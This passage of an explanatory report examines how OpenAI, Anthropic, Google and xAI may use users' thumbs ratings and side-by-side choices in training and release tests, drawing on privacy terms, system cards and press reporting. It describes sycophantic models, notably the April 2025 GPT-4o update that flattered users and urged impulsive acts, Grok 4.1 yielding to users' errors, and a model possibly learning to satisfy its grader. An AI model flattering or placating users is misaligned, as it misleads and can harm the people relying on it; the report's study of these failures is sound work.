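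The broad reading seems more likely overall, though someone who has opted out of training could fairly object to it. OpenAI's exception applies to people who "choose to provide feedback", and users of the two-answer screen often feel that they had no choice. They could argue that clicking an answer in order to continue is different from deciding to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But users can apparently decline, at least in some versions. Young (2025), in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, describes skipping both answers when short of time. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a few words to its help page.

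Anthropic's terms are broad enough to raise the same question. Its February 2025 privacy policy defined feedback as including "rating an Output in response to an Input", with the thumbs icons as an example. ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*, a record from a site that archives companies' terms, shows the clause was still there in September 2026. The only change was that Anthropic "may" store the conversation, rather than "will". Picking the better of two answers arguably counts as rating them, but Anthropic's pages on training and feedback don't mention users making side-by-side choices. The training notice describes people evaluating several answers to one prompt, but it calls them "human reviewers", which suggests paid annotators or staff.

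#### Google's voting policy

Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio removes most of this doubt. As of October 2026, it covers two kinds of comparison. Inline Preference Voting is the two-answer screen that occasionally appears in a normal chat. Build Arena, part of AI Studio's app-building tool, lets users compare the code and apps that models produce. Google reserves the right to use feedback from both, along with thumbs ratings and written comments, to "provide, improve, and develop" its products and "machine learning technologies".

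This wording permits both training and release testing, and Google doesn't tell users which one a particular vote is for. Its description of the voting screen is also compatible with both. Google says there that votes help it understand which answers users find most helpful. That sounds more like evaluation, but the same votes could also train a reward model to predict which answers users will find most helpful.

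Google has also changed the page. In a June 2026 copy at Tech Dev Notes' *pages/feedback-policies.txt* (2026), Google promised to disconnect the data from the user's Google account, API key and cloud project "before reviewers see or annotate it", and told users they could skip the vote. By October, Google had removed the promise and replaced the statement about skipping with a general one that feedback is voluntary. Google may still disconnect the data, since the policy refers readers to separate terms and a privacy policy for the details. The older text also shows that Google expected reviewers to add their own labels to conversations in which users had voted. A vote could therefore lead to new labeled training data even if Google never trained on the vote itself.

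### A rating that Anthropic rules out for training

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the company records only the rating when a user answers, not the conversation, and describes the survey as "a simple product satisfaction metric". Selecting "Dismiss" also counts as a response, and Anthropic records nothing else in that case.

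Claude Code may then ask a second question, whether Anthropic can look at the transcript to improve the tool. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation, including any source code. It first removes API keys and access tokens (codes that let programs use online services) that match known patterns. Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months. It promises that survey responses, explicitly including these transcripts, "cannot be used to train our AI models".

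Before Anthropic published this explanation, the blogger who quoted OpenAI's exception in 2025 feared that even dismissing Anthropic's survey would count as feedback and release the session, despite having opted out of training. The blogger tested this and saw a brief message of thanks for the feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's models. The documentation now rules out releasing a session this way, but users couldn't have known that from the survey alone.

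The promise doesn't cover Claude Code's `/feedback` command, which sends Anthropic the full conversation history. Anthropic keeps those transcripts for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products and services. It normally keeps Claude Code data for only 30 days if a user on a personal plan has refused training.

Anthropic keeps the survey out of training, but the ratings can still help it evaluate models. If satisfaction falls after the company switches some users to a new model, it has learned something about that model, even though it cannot see what anyone was working on. None of these companies promises to keep ratings out of evaluation.

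### Temporary chats

All four companies offer a kind of chat that they don't use for training. OpenAI and Google call it a temporary chat, Anthropic an incognito chat, and xAI a private chat. In *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, from December 2026, OpenAI promises not to use these chats to improve its models "while they remain temporary", but says it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's usual settings.

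This promise can conflict with the exception for feedback. Young describes a side-by-side comparison appearing in a temporary chat about end-of-life planning and a father's Alzheimer's disease. If Young had picked an answer, the exception might have let OpenAI train on the chat despite the promise. OpenAI doesn't explain which rule applies. The exception is addressed to people who have opted out of training, so the stricter rule for temporary chats may well take priority. Even then, OpenAI could count the vote in a release test.

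Google avoids the problem in its Gemini app by not letting users give feedback in temporary chats, according to *Use Gemini Apps*. Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has otherwise allowed training, but its page doesn't explain what happens if someone clicks thumbs up or down in one.

### Business accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't normally train on what their business customers write, but a rating can be an exception here too. According to a page for Anthropic's business customers, as of August 2026, if someone sends feedback, for instance with a thumbs button, Anthropic may train on the chats or coding sessions involved. An employee who sends feedback can therefore allow training that the employer's plan would otherwise rule out. An employer on a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off the "Rate chats" setting for the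 whole organization.

Customers of OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software, have to opt in to sharing feedback. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, as of September 2026, an organization's owner has to turn on feedback sharing before its members can use it. Members then see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models. The button lets them send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

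OpenAI is unusually direct in saying that it will use shared data both to measure the quality of models and to "inform future evaluation and training of models". This policy covers organizations that have agreed to share data, not people using ChatGPT at home. OpenAI also offers some organizations free use of its models, up to a million tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones, in return for sharing their ordinary traffic. The offer suggests that the data is valuable to OpenAI even without ratings.

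Google may apply different terms to work and school accounts than to personal Gemini accounts. According to its April 2026 help page, school users and some work users also cannot add comments or attachments to a rating.

### Permission is not evidence of training

Companies have good reasons to write broad terms. A policy that permits training on ratings covers current and possible future uses, so the company does not have to ask again. A feedback clause may also be standard. ConductAtlas counts clauses of the same type as Anthropic's in the terms of 286 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Such a clause therefore shows very little about whether a company has trained a model on anyone's choice.

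xAI shows how large the gap can be. For Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an assessment from December 2025, researchers at Stanford University looked for a list of the main sources of user data that xAI used to build its model. They found xAI's privacy policy, which allows it to use thumbs ratings to "develop and improve" its service and for research. They gave xAI zero for this item, because the policy didn't directly answer the question. A reader can learn from xAI's terms that it may train on feedback, but not whether it has done so, for which model, or with how many ratings.

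Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*, which summarizes a study of American developers' privacy policies, reports that the policies lack essential information about what the companies do.

A promise not to train is more informative than permission to train, which a company can leave unused without legal risk. Anthropic made such a promise about the Claude Code survey. Outsiders can't check whether the company keeps it, but breaking it would mislead customers and carry legal risks.

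The table below shows the terms for each kind of rating. "Not named" means the published terms cover feedback in general but don't mention that kind of rating.

| Product and rating | Training | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, thumbs | Permitted, with the whole conversation, even after opting out | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, side-by-side choice | Not named; probably permitted as feedback | November 2026 |
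| ChatGPT, any rating in a temporary chat | Chat excluded; effect of a rating unclear | December 2026 |
| OpenAI API Playground, thumbs-down | Permitted if the organization's owner turns on sharing | September 2026 |
| Claude, thumbs on a personal account | Permitted, with the whole conversation | December 2025 |
| Claude, thumbs on a business account | Permitted, but owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn ratings off | August 2026 |
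| Claude, side-by-side choice | Not named | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, session survey | Excluded | May 2026 |
| Google AI Studio, side-by-side choice or thumbs | Permitted, under "machine learning technologies" | October 2026 |
| Gemini app, thumbs | Permitted, even with Keep activity off | October 2026 |
| Gemini app, side-by-side choice | Not named | October 2026 |
| Grok, thumbs | Permitted, even after opting out | May 2025 |
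| Grok, side-by-side choice | Not named | May 2025 |

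## What labs say they did with user choices

OpenAI's most detailed account of what it did with users' ratings concerns an update it had to withdraw. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 2 May, after restoring the old version, OpenAI explained how it had trained, tested and approved the update.

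### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company's developers tried many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single candidate. They first trained the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. When choosing these signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects the resulting model.

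The candidate then went through four kinds of review:

1. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experts inside the company spent time talking to the model.
3. Safety evaluations could block a release. They dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress.
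4. In a small A/B test, which came after the safety checks, some users received the new model. OpenAI looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

Side-by-side choices appear only in the fourth step, as evidence about a finished candidate. Thumbs ratings appear there too, but OpenAI had also used them earlier to train this update, through an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. A thumbs rating could therefore affect both what the model learned and whether OpenAI released it.

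OpenAI may still have used side-by-side choices in training. It gives the thumbs signal as one example of the update's changes, some of which were meant to "better incorporate user feedback", and doesn't explain how it normally measures whether users like an answer. Side-by-side choices would be an obvious way to measure this.

### How a new signal weakened the old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't describe that signal or give any weights, but an invented example shows how a signal can lose influence without being changed.

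Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one 0.6. On a signal that predicts thumbs, the candid answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the candid answer leads by 0.2. If the thumbs signal gets 15 per cent of the weight, the lead is:

0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.095

The candid answer is still ahead, so a developer testing this change alone might see little wrong with it. Now suppose a colleague adds another signal with the same taste, also at 15 per cent. Tested alone, it gives the same reassuring result. With both in place, the calculation is:

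0.70 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 0.5 = −0.01

The flattering answer is now slightly ahead. If β is 0.1 and both answers are equally likely at the start, the trained model would, under the earlier formula for ideal training, give the candid answer 88 per cent of the time with the primary signal alone, 72 per cent with one addition and 48 per cent with both.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The other changes involved fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It was more definite about ratings, which it said can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

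OpenAI also defended the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may click it for a correct answer or a compliment. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into rewards, but presumably it trained a reward model to predict them.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

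OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' impressions. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. No other public document shows so directly that users' reactions helped decide the release of a ChatGPT model. But OpenAI gives only the overall result of the A/B test, so side-by-side choices may have favoured the update strongly, slightly or not at all.

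The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the candidate partly to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups among the evidence for releasing it. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The experts were checking whether the model behaved as the Model Spec required, so their unease, though vague, was evidence that the votes didn't provide.

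OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly but did not change the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

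### Had OpenAI trained on thumbs before?

OpenAI published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, three days before the detailed one, and the two differ on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the shorter post, OpenAI says it teaches its models to apply its principles "by incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", and that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Read alone, this post suggests that OpenAI had long trained on thumbs ratings and had now relied on them too heavily. The 2 May post describes them as an "additional reward signal", which is easy to read as an admission that OpenAI had just started using them.

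Both statements can be true. OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings less directly for some time, for instance to choose which conversations to train on, and then made them a separate reward in April. Or it may already have had one reward based on thumbs and added another. The remark that the signal is "often useful" suggests some earlier experience with it, though that could have come from experiments. The first post may also have described a new practice as if it were an old one. It is safe to conclude that OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward in training the April update, but how much they shaped earlier versions of GPT-4o remains unclear.

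In the first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback. Neither post contains a promise to stop training on ratings.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first, announce small updates, and explain their known limitations.

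Later documents show that OpenAI introduced the tests. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI says it graded answers for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the grades as rewards in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training rewards and the test scores. If so, GPT-5 may have scored better partly because it had learned to satisfy that grader.

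OpenAI also changed what it measured in A/B tests. Its tests in April had lacked a measure that could show sycophancy in enough detail. For GPT-5's fast model, it took a random sample of answers from early tests and checked how many were sycophantic. The share was 69 per cent lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying users. This measurement doesn't depend on whether users noticed the flattery or objected to it.

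After GPT-5's release, OpenAI made the model warmer because users found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its forum, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI called the changes subtle, gave "Good question" as an example, and reported that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. This fits two of the promises, since OpenAI tested for the problem and announced a small change. It also shows that users' reactions were still making the model friendlier.

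In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. It added tests for emotional reliance in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

There is less evidence on whether a bad result can stop a launch. The GPT-5 card gives sycophancy scores but no threshold that would have blocked the release. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model has to pass before staff can use it. This is closer to what OpenAI promised and comes earlier than the promise required, but it doesn't establish that sycophancy alone would block a model. GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

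### xAI's test of Grok 4.1

xAI published a win rate for Grok 4.1, which OpenAI didn't do for the April update. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI quietly moved a growing share of traffic on its website, mobile apps and the social network X to preliminary builds of the model. During those two weeks it ran "continuous blind pairwise evaluations on live traffic", in which Grok 4.1 beat the previous production model 64.78 per cent of the time. xAI announced the release on 17 November.

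This looks like a release test with side-by-side choices, but xAI leaves out most of the details needed to confirm that. It doesn't give the number of comparisons, and the two decimal places don't imply a large sample, since 103 wins in 159 comparisons would round to 64.78 per cent. Even with so few, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 72 per cent, so sample size is probably not the main weakness, particularly for a test on live traffic.

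Who the judges were matters more. "Blind" means only that they didn't know which model had written which answer. xAI may have asked users to choose between two answers, or it may have taken users' prompts, generated an answer from each model, and given the pairs to paid annotators or another AI model. In the same announcement, xAI introduces its results from LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, as "blind human preference evaluations", but its description of the rollout doesn't include the word "human". The omission may be accidental, but because of it the 64.78 per cent can't be treated as a count of users' votes.

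xAI also tested several preliminary builds and doesn't explain whether the figure covers all of them or only the last. If it picked the build with the best result, some of the lead would be luck. Nor does it say whether the result decided the release, or whether the comparisons became training data. Results from the first week could have helped xAI choose or improve the builds it tested in the second.

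xAI is more forthcoming about training, where it gives the main role to AI graders. To improve Grok's style, personality and helpfulness, which have no answer key, it used advanced reasoning models as reward models, so that they could evaluate answers "autonomously" and at scale. But people's judgements played some part as well. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning on human feedback alongside AI graders and rewards that can be checked automatically. It also lists "data from users or contractors" among the sources for the first stage of training. The human feedback could therefore have come from Grok's users, from paid annotators or from both.

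The card also shows an increase in sycophancy, as happened with GPT-4o. xAI tested how often the model gave in when a user asked a question and suggested a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The rate was 0.07 for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1, it was 0.19 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't, although xAI had specifically trained it to be less sycophantic. xAI released the model despite this result, whereas OpenAI had no such measurement in April.

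xAI changed many things between the two models and doesn't explain the increase in sycophancy, so it isn't clear that preferences caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models and found that training on preferences was not the main source. In one family, OLMo 3, that stage raised the rate of agreement with users' opinions by 2.2 points, while a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards raised it by 11.7. The Grok figures do show that a model can win nearly two thirds of comparisons and still go along with users' mistakes about three times as often as an earlier model from the same company.

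### Training a router is different from training a chatbot

OpenAI's one explicit statement about training on preferences in GPT-5 concerns the router, which chose which of several models would answer. Fortune (2025) reported after the launch that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. OpenAI trained the router on the preference rates mentioned earlier, on measured correctness, and on cases where users switched models themselves. When a user gets a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model, the switch shows which model the router should have picked.

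Training a chat model on preferences changes what it writes, while training a router on them changes only which model answers a given prompt. Suppose users prefer the reasoning model's answer in 75 per cent of comparisons on mathematics but only 45 per cent of those on birthday greetings. A router can learn from those rates to send mathematics to the reasoning model and greetings to the fast one, without making either model better at either task.

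Training a router is closer to a release test than to RLHF, except that the company picks a winning model for each kind of request instead of one for everybody. The router also has much less to learn, because it chooses among a handful of models rather than all possible texts, so updating it continuously is practical. The risk of rewarding flattery is smaller, but if users prefer one model because it flatters them more, the router will learn to use that model more.

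A router also has to account for cost and waiting time, which people comparing two finished answers may ignore. The Decoder, citing WIRED, links OpenAI's partial withdrawal of the router in December 2025 to a fall in daily use. If that is right, OpenAI judged the router by whether people came back, which the preference rates had not measured.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's more recent system cards contain little about ratings. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the sources of training data, a phrase that also appears in the GPT-5 card. The phrase is broad enough to cover both side-by-side choices and ordinary prompts. The cards also rarely include results from tests on live users. The GPT-5.5 card (OpenAI, 2026) states that results in OpenAI's system cards come from offline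 evaluations unless otherwise noted. A card could therefore omit a model's win rate among ChatGPT users even if that rate was decisive.

The system cards do show OpenAI using another user signal to build tests. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, points out that OpenAI measured hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. The GPT-5.6 card also has a section on such cases. A user's flag on one model's mistake can therefore help choose a question for testing a later model, and so affect that model's results.

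OpenAI can also use people's conversations in a release test without asking them to judge anything. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automated grader then checked the new answers for content that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 of the new model's turns would violate its harassment policy, and that the rate of forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. It used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving its models, so the training setting also controls this kind of test. OpenAI doesn't say the same about votes in an A/B test.

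European law now requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The template includes two questions about user data, and the answers are more informative than a privacy policy because they describe a particular model.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, answers "no" to whether OpenAI trained the model on users' interactions with it. It answers "yes" for interactions with the company's other products and services, and names ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. Taken literally, the first answer means that if some users tried GPT-6 Astra in a release test, their votes didn't train it. The second could cover votes ChatGPT users cast on earlier models, but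 OpenAI mentions only "interactions", so it may have used the conversations but not the votes.

Google comes closer to saying that it trains on users' preferences. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training. It also states that it trains AI models on data from users of its products, including their chats with the Gemini app, but it never connects the two statements. The preferences could have come from people voting in AI Studio, from paid annotators, or from both, and the chats could have been used in training without any ratings attached.

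In an undated description of how it makes Claude safe, Anthropic says human trainers review the model's answers during training and reinforce the better ones. It also monitors how Claude behaves after release and uses what it learns to improve safety. Neither practice requires users to choose between answers, and Anthropic doesn't mention such choices in describing them.

AIAL, an Irish research lab, grades the European summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* table covers dozens of models and gives every graded summary from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a C or C+ for transparency. The lab's complaints in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) include vague wording, single documents that cover many models, and summaries that are very hard to find. Better answers might still not reveal what happened to a side-by-side choice, because the template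 asks about "user interactions", with inputs and prompts as its examples, and has no separate question about ratings.

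## What insiders told reporters about ChatGPT

The most direct public evidence that side-by-side choices have trained a chatbot comes from people who helped train GPT-4o. They spoke anonymously to Sam Schechner, Berber Jin and Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal for *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (December 2025). They said GPT-4o did so well with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on "a distillation of which responses people preferred" in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Low (2025) reposted the article on a blog under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

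### What the training did to GPT-4o

Before GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, OpenAI built versions trained heavily on user signals, which are user actions that a company logs as signs of satisfaction. These versions did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously in the public voting site LM Arena, it did far better than staff had expected. Schechner and colleagues give no scores for either result. If the insiders are right, the training made the model's answers more appealing without making the model much more capable, a plausible result of rewarding answers that people like.

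The timing also suggests that OpenAI was training on users' choices before the public had used GPT-4o. The answers in those comparisons must have come from earlier models or test versions of the new one.

The insiders also credit user signals with a large rise in daily users. One called it a "'wow' bump", as opposed to a small but statistically significant one. The article has no figure for the rise, and it isn't clear what OpenAI compared. If the company randomly gave some users a model trained with the signals and others a model trained without them, it could attribute the difference to the signals. If staff only watched the daily total climb on internal dashboards, part of the rise could have come from GPT-4o's other features, such as handling speech and images.

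This success led engineers to keep using the signals when they trained later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but the reporters don't describe the evidence behind those warnings.

More than one person with first-hand knowledge described LUPO, but readers can't tell how many did, or whether the same people made the other claims. Someone who worked on a popular model might overstate what made it popular, and someone who lost an argument about safety might overstate the warnings. Such exaggeration is less likely to affect the claim that OpenAI trained on the choices at all than claims about how much difference the training made.

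### How choices could become a reward

In machine learning, "distillation" usually means training one model to imitate another, often a small model to imitate a large one. The reporters may have used the word in its everyday sense, to mean extracting the essentials from many choices. One insider's explanation suggests that OpenAI used a reward model. This person said the company trained a language model to "copy the users" and match their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and that then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

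LUPO was therefore probably a form of RLHF with users in place of paid annotators. DPO has a similar name but doesn't use a reward model. OpenAI could also have used distillation in the technical sense, perhaps by training a large reward model on the choices and then a smaller one to imitate its scores. The article doesn't explain "local" either. It may mean that the method optimized each answer without regard to the rest of the conversation or the user's satisfaction weeks later. This is only a guess, though it would fit OpenAI's later admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

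The claimed volume of millions of comparisons a day is believable, even though most people rarely see one. If ChatGPT showed three million a day in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users, the average user would have seen one about once every 24 weeks.

This volume is also far more than most release tests need. If only one user in ten answered, OpenAI would still collect 300,000 choices a day. By the earlier formula, that is enough to distinguish a true win rate of about 50.3 per cent from an even split. OpenAI could therefore have trained on choices and still had enough for its tests. The volume doesn't prove that it did, because OpenAI could have used the extra choices to run many tests at once or to compare results by language and subject.

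As training data, 300,000 choices would match the largest set that Aouad and colleagues tried. Their formula implies that ten times as many would raise the best achievable gain by only about 9 per cent. The daily flow was probably more valuable to OpenAI because it supplied fresh choices as reward models went out of date.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the comparisons shown to users were used in training. The weight of the resulting score relative to OpenAI's other rewards is also unknown, since "heavily" is too vague to establish it. It is also not known whose choices OpenAI used. Its terms probably let it train even on choices from people who had opted out, but the insiders didn't tell the reporters whether it had done so.

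### How OpenAI picked the April update

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes the other use of people's reactions, in release testing, and covers the sycophantic update of April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for it. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

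Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for that update, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released HH even though the team, according to three employees, had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

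This matches OpenAI's own account on the main point, that favourable results from users outweighed the testers' doubts. The software developer Willison (2025) had already called this the biggest mistake when OpenAI published its explanation in May.

The Times account differs from OpenAI's on the number of candidates. OpenAI described combining many separately tested changes into a single model and then evaluating it, which sounds like a yes-or-no decision. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI tried several combinations. The number matters because, if users enjoy flattery, picking the most popular of, say, five versions favours flattery more strongly than approving or rejecting one.

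The employees' statement that users "preferred" HH could refer to side-by-side choices, thumbs ratings or both. OpenAI was interested in return visits before it tested HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to measure how often people used the chatbot, a step that was controversial inside the company. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that users' return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

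OpenAI's teams investigated HH's flattery and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The company had meanwhile gone back to GG, the version from late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

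OpenAI added the thumbs-based reward for the April update, so it can't have caused flattery in a version released in March. LUPO might have, since OpenAI had apparently been training GPT-4o on side-by-side choices for about a year by then. Other parts of the training could also have contributed, and nobody has published a comparison of GPT-4o with and without LUPO.

### How the insiders' account fits OpenAI's

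In explaining the April update, OpenAI said it used side-by-side preferences in the release test, whereas the Journal's sources said it used them in training. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI could count a user's choice in a release test and later use the same choice to train the next update.

Besides LUPO, Schechner and colleagues describe side-by-side tests at OpenAI that contributed to an internal figure called the "win rate". They don't report that the same records were used for both training and the win rate. OpenAI might have kept two collections, with comparisons between models for the win rate and comparisons between answers from a single model for training.

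The dates are compatible too. In May 2025 OpenAI called thumbs ratings an "additional" reward signal, and the insiders describe training on choices before May 2024. The simplest explanation is that side-by-side choices were already a regular part of training when OpenAI added the thumbs ratings. If so, HH's good win rate in April was weak evidence that it was a better model, because OpenAI had trained it to win that kind of comparison.

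In the responses the Journal printed, OpenAI did not deny the claim about training. The company said it had adjusted its training so that signals from user feedback would not become too powerful in future models. A spokeswoman added that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Limiting a signal's power implies still using it, so this is close to an admission that OpenAI kept training with user feedback in some form. It doesn't confirm LUPO, because "user feedback" could mean thumbs ratings alone.

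Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, was equally general when she answered questions on Reddit about the April update. She wrote that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, with Google gaining on ChatGPT, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and telling them to put other projects aside and improve the chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported the next day that Altman had not specified which fixes to prioritize. A week later, Schechner and colleagues quoted a passage in which he made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority. As an example, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Bloomberg's source may have meant only that he hadn't listed particular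 changes to the product.

The reporters take "user signals" to include side-by-side choices, though the quoted words don't mention them. The reference to LM Arena supports this reading, because training on side-by-side choices in ChatGPT would be an obvious way to win more comparisons on that site. Altman may also have had thumbs ratings in mind. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* takes the same quotations from the Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

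OpenAI was already under pressure to get people to use ChatGPT more. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley had declared a "code orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. The Journal reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now enjoy the benefits.

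A memo is better evidence of what a chief executive wanted than of what engineers then did. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.2 and planned to follow it in January with another model that had a better personality. The reporters don't connect either model with new training on users' choices.

### Later reporting and lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying its use was declining. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* cites a later Journal report that executives had also admitted internally that they didn't have the model's harmful effects under control. This makes Altman's confidence in December look premature, at least for GPT-4o. The Journal report doesn't show whether OpenAI uses LUPO, or something like it, to train newer models.

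Prosecutors and courts may be able to obtain records that reporters could not. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

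Lawsuits against OpenAI are a weaker source than the insiders. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI improves ChatGPT with users' conversations by default, but OpenAI already says this on its help pages. For claims that go beyond the defendants' public statements, Florida relies on "information and belief", the legal phrase for allegations made without first-hand knowledge. Eight more states sued in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and make users dependent. If these cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the states could ask for GPT-4o's training records, which should show how many user choices OpenAI used and how much weight it gave them.

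## Published experiments on live products

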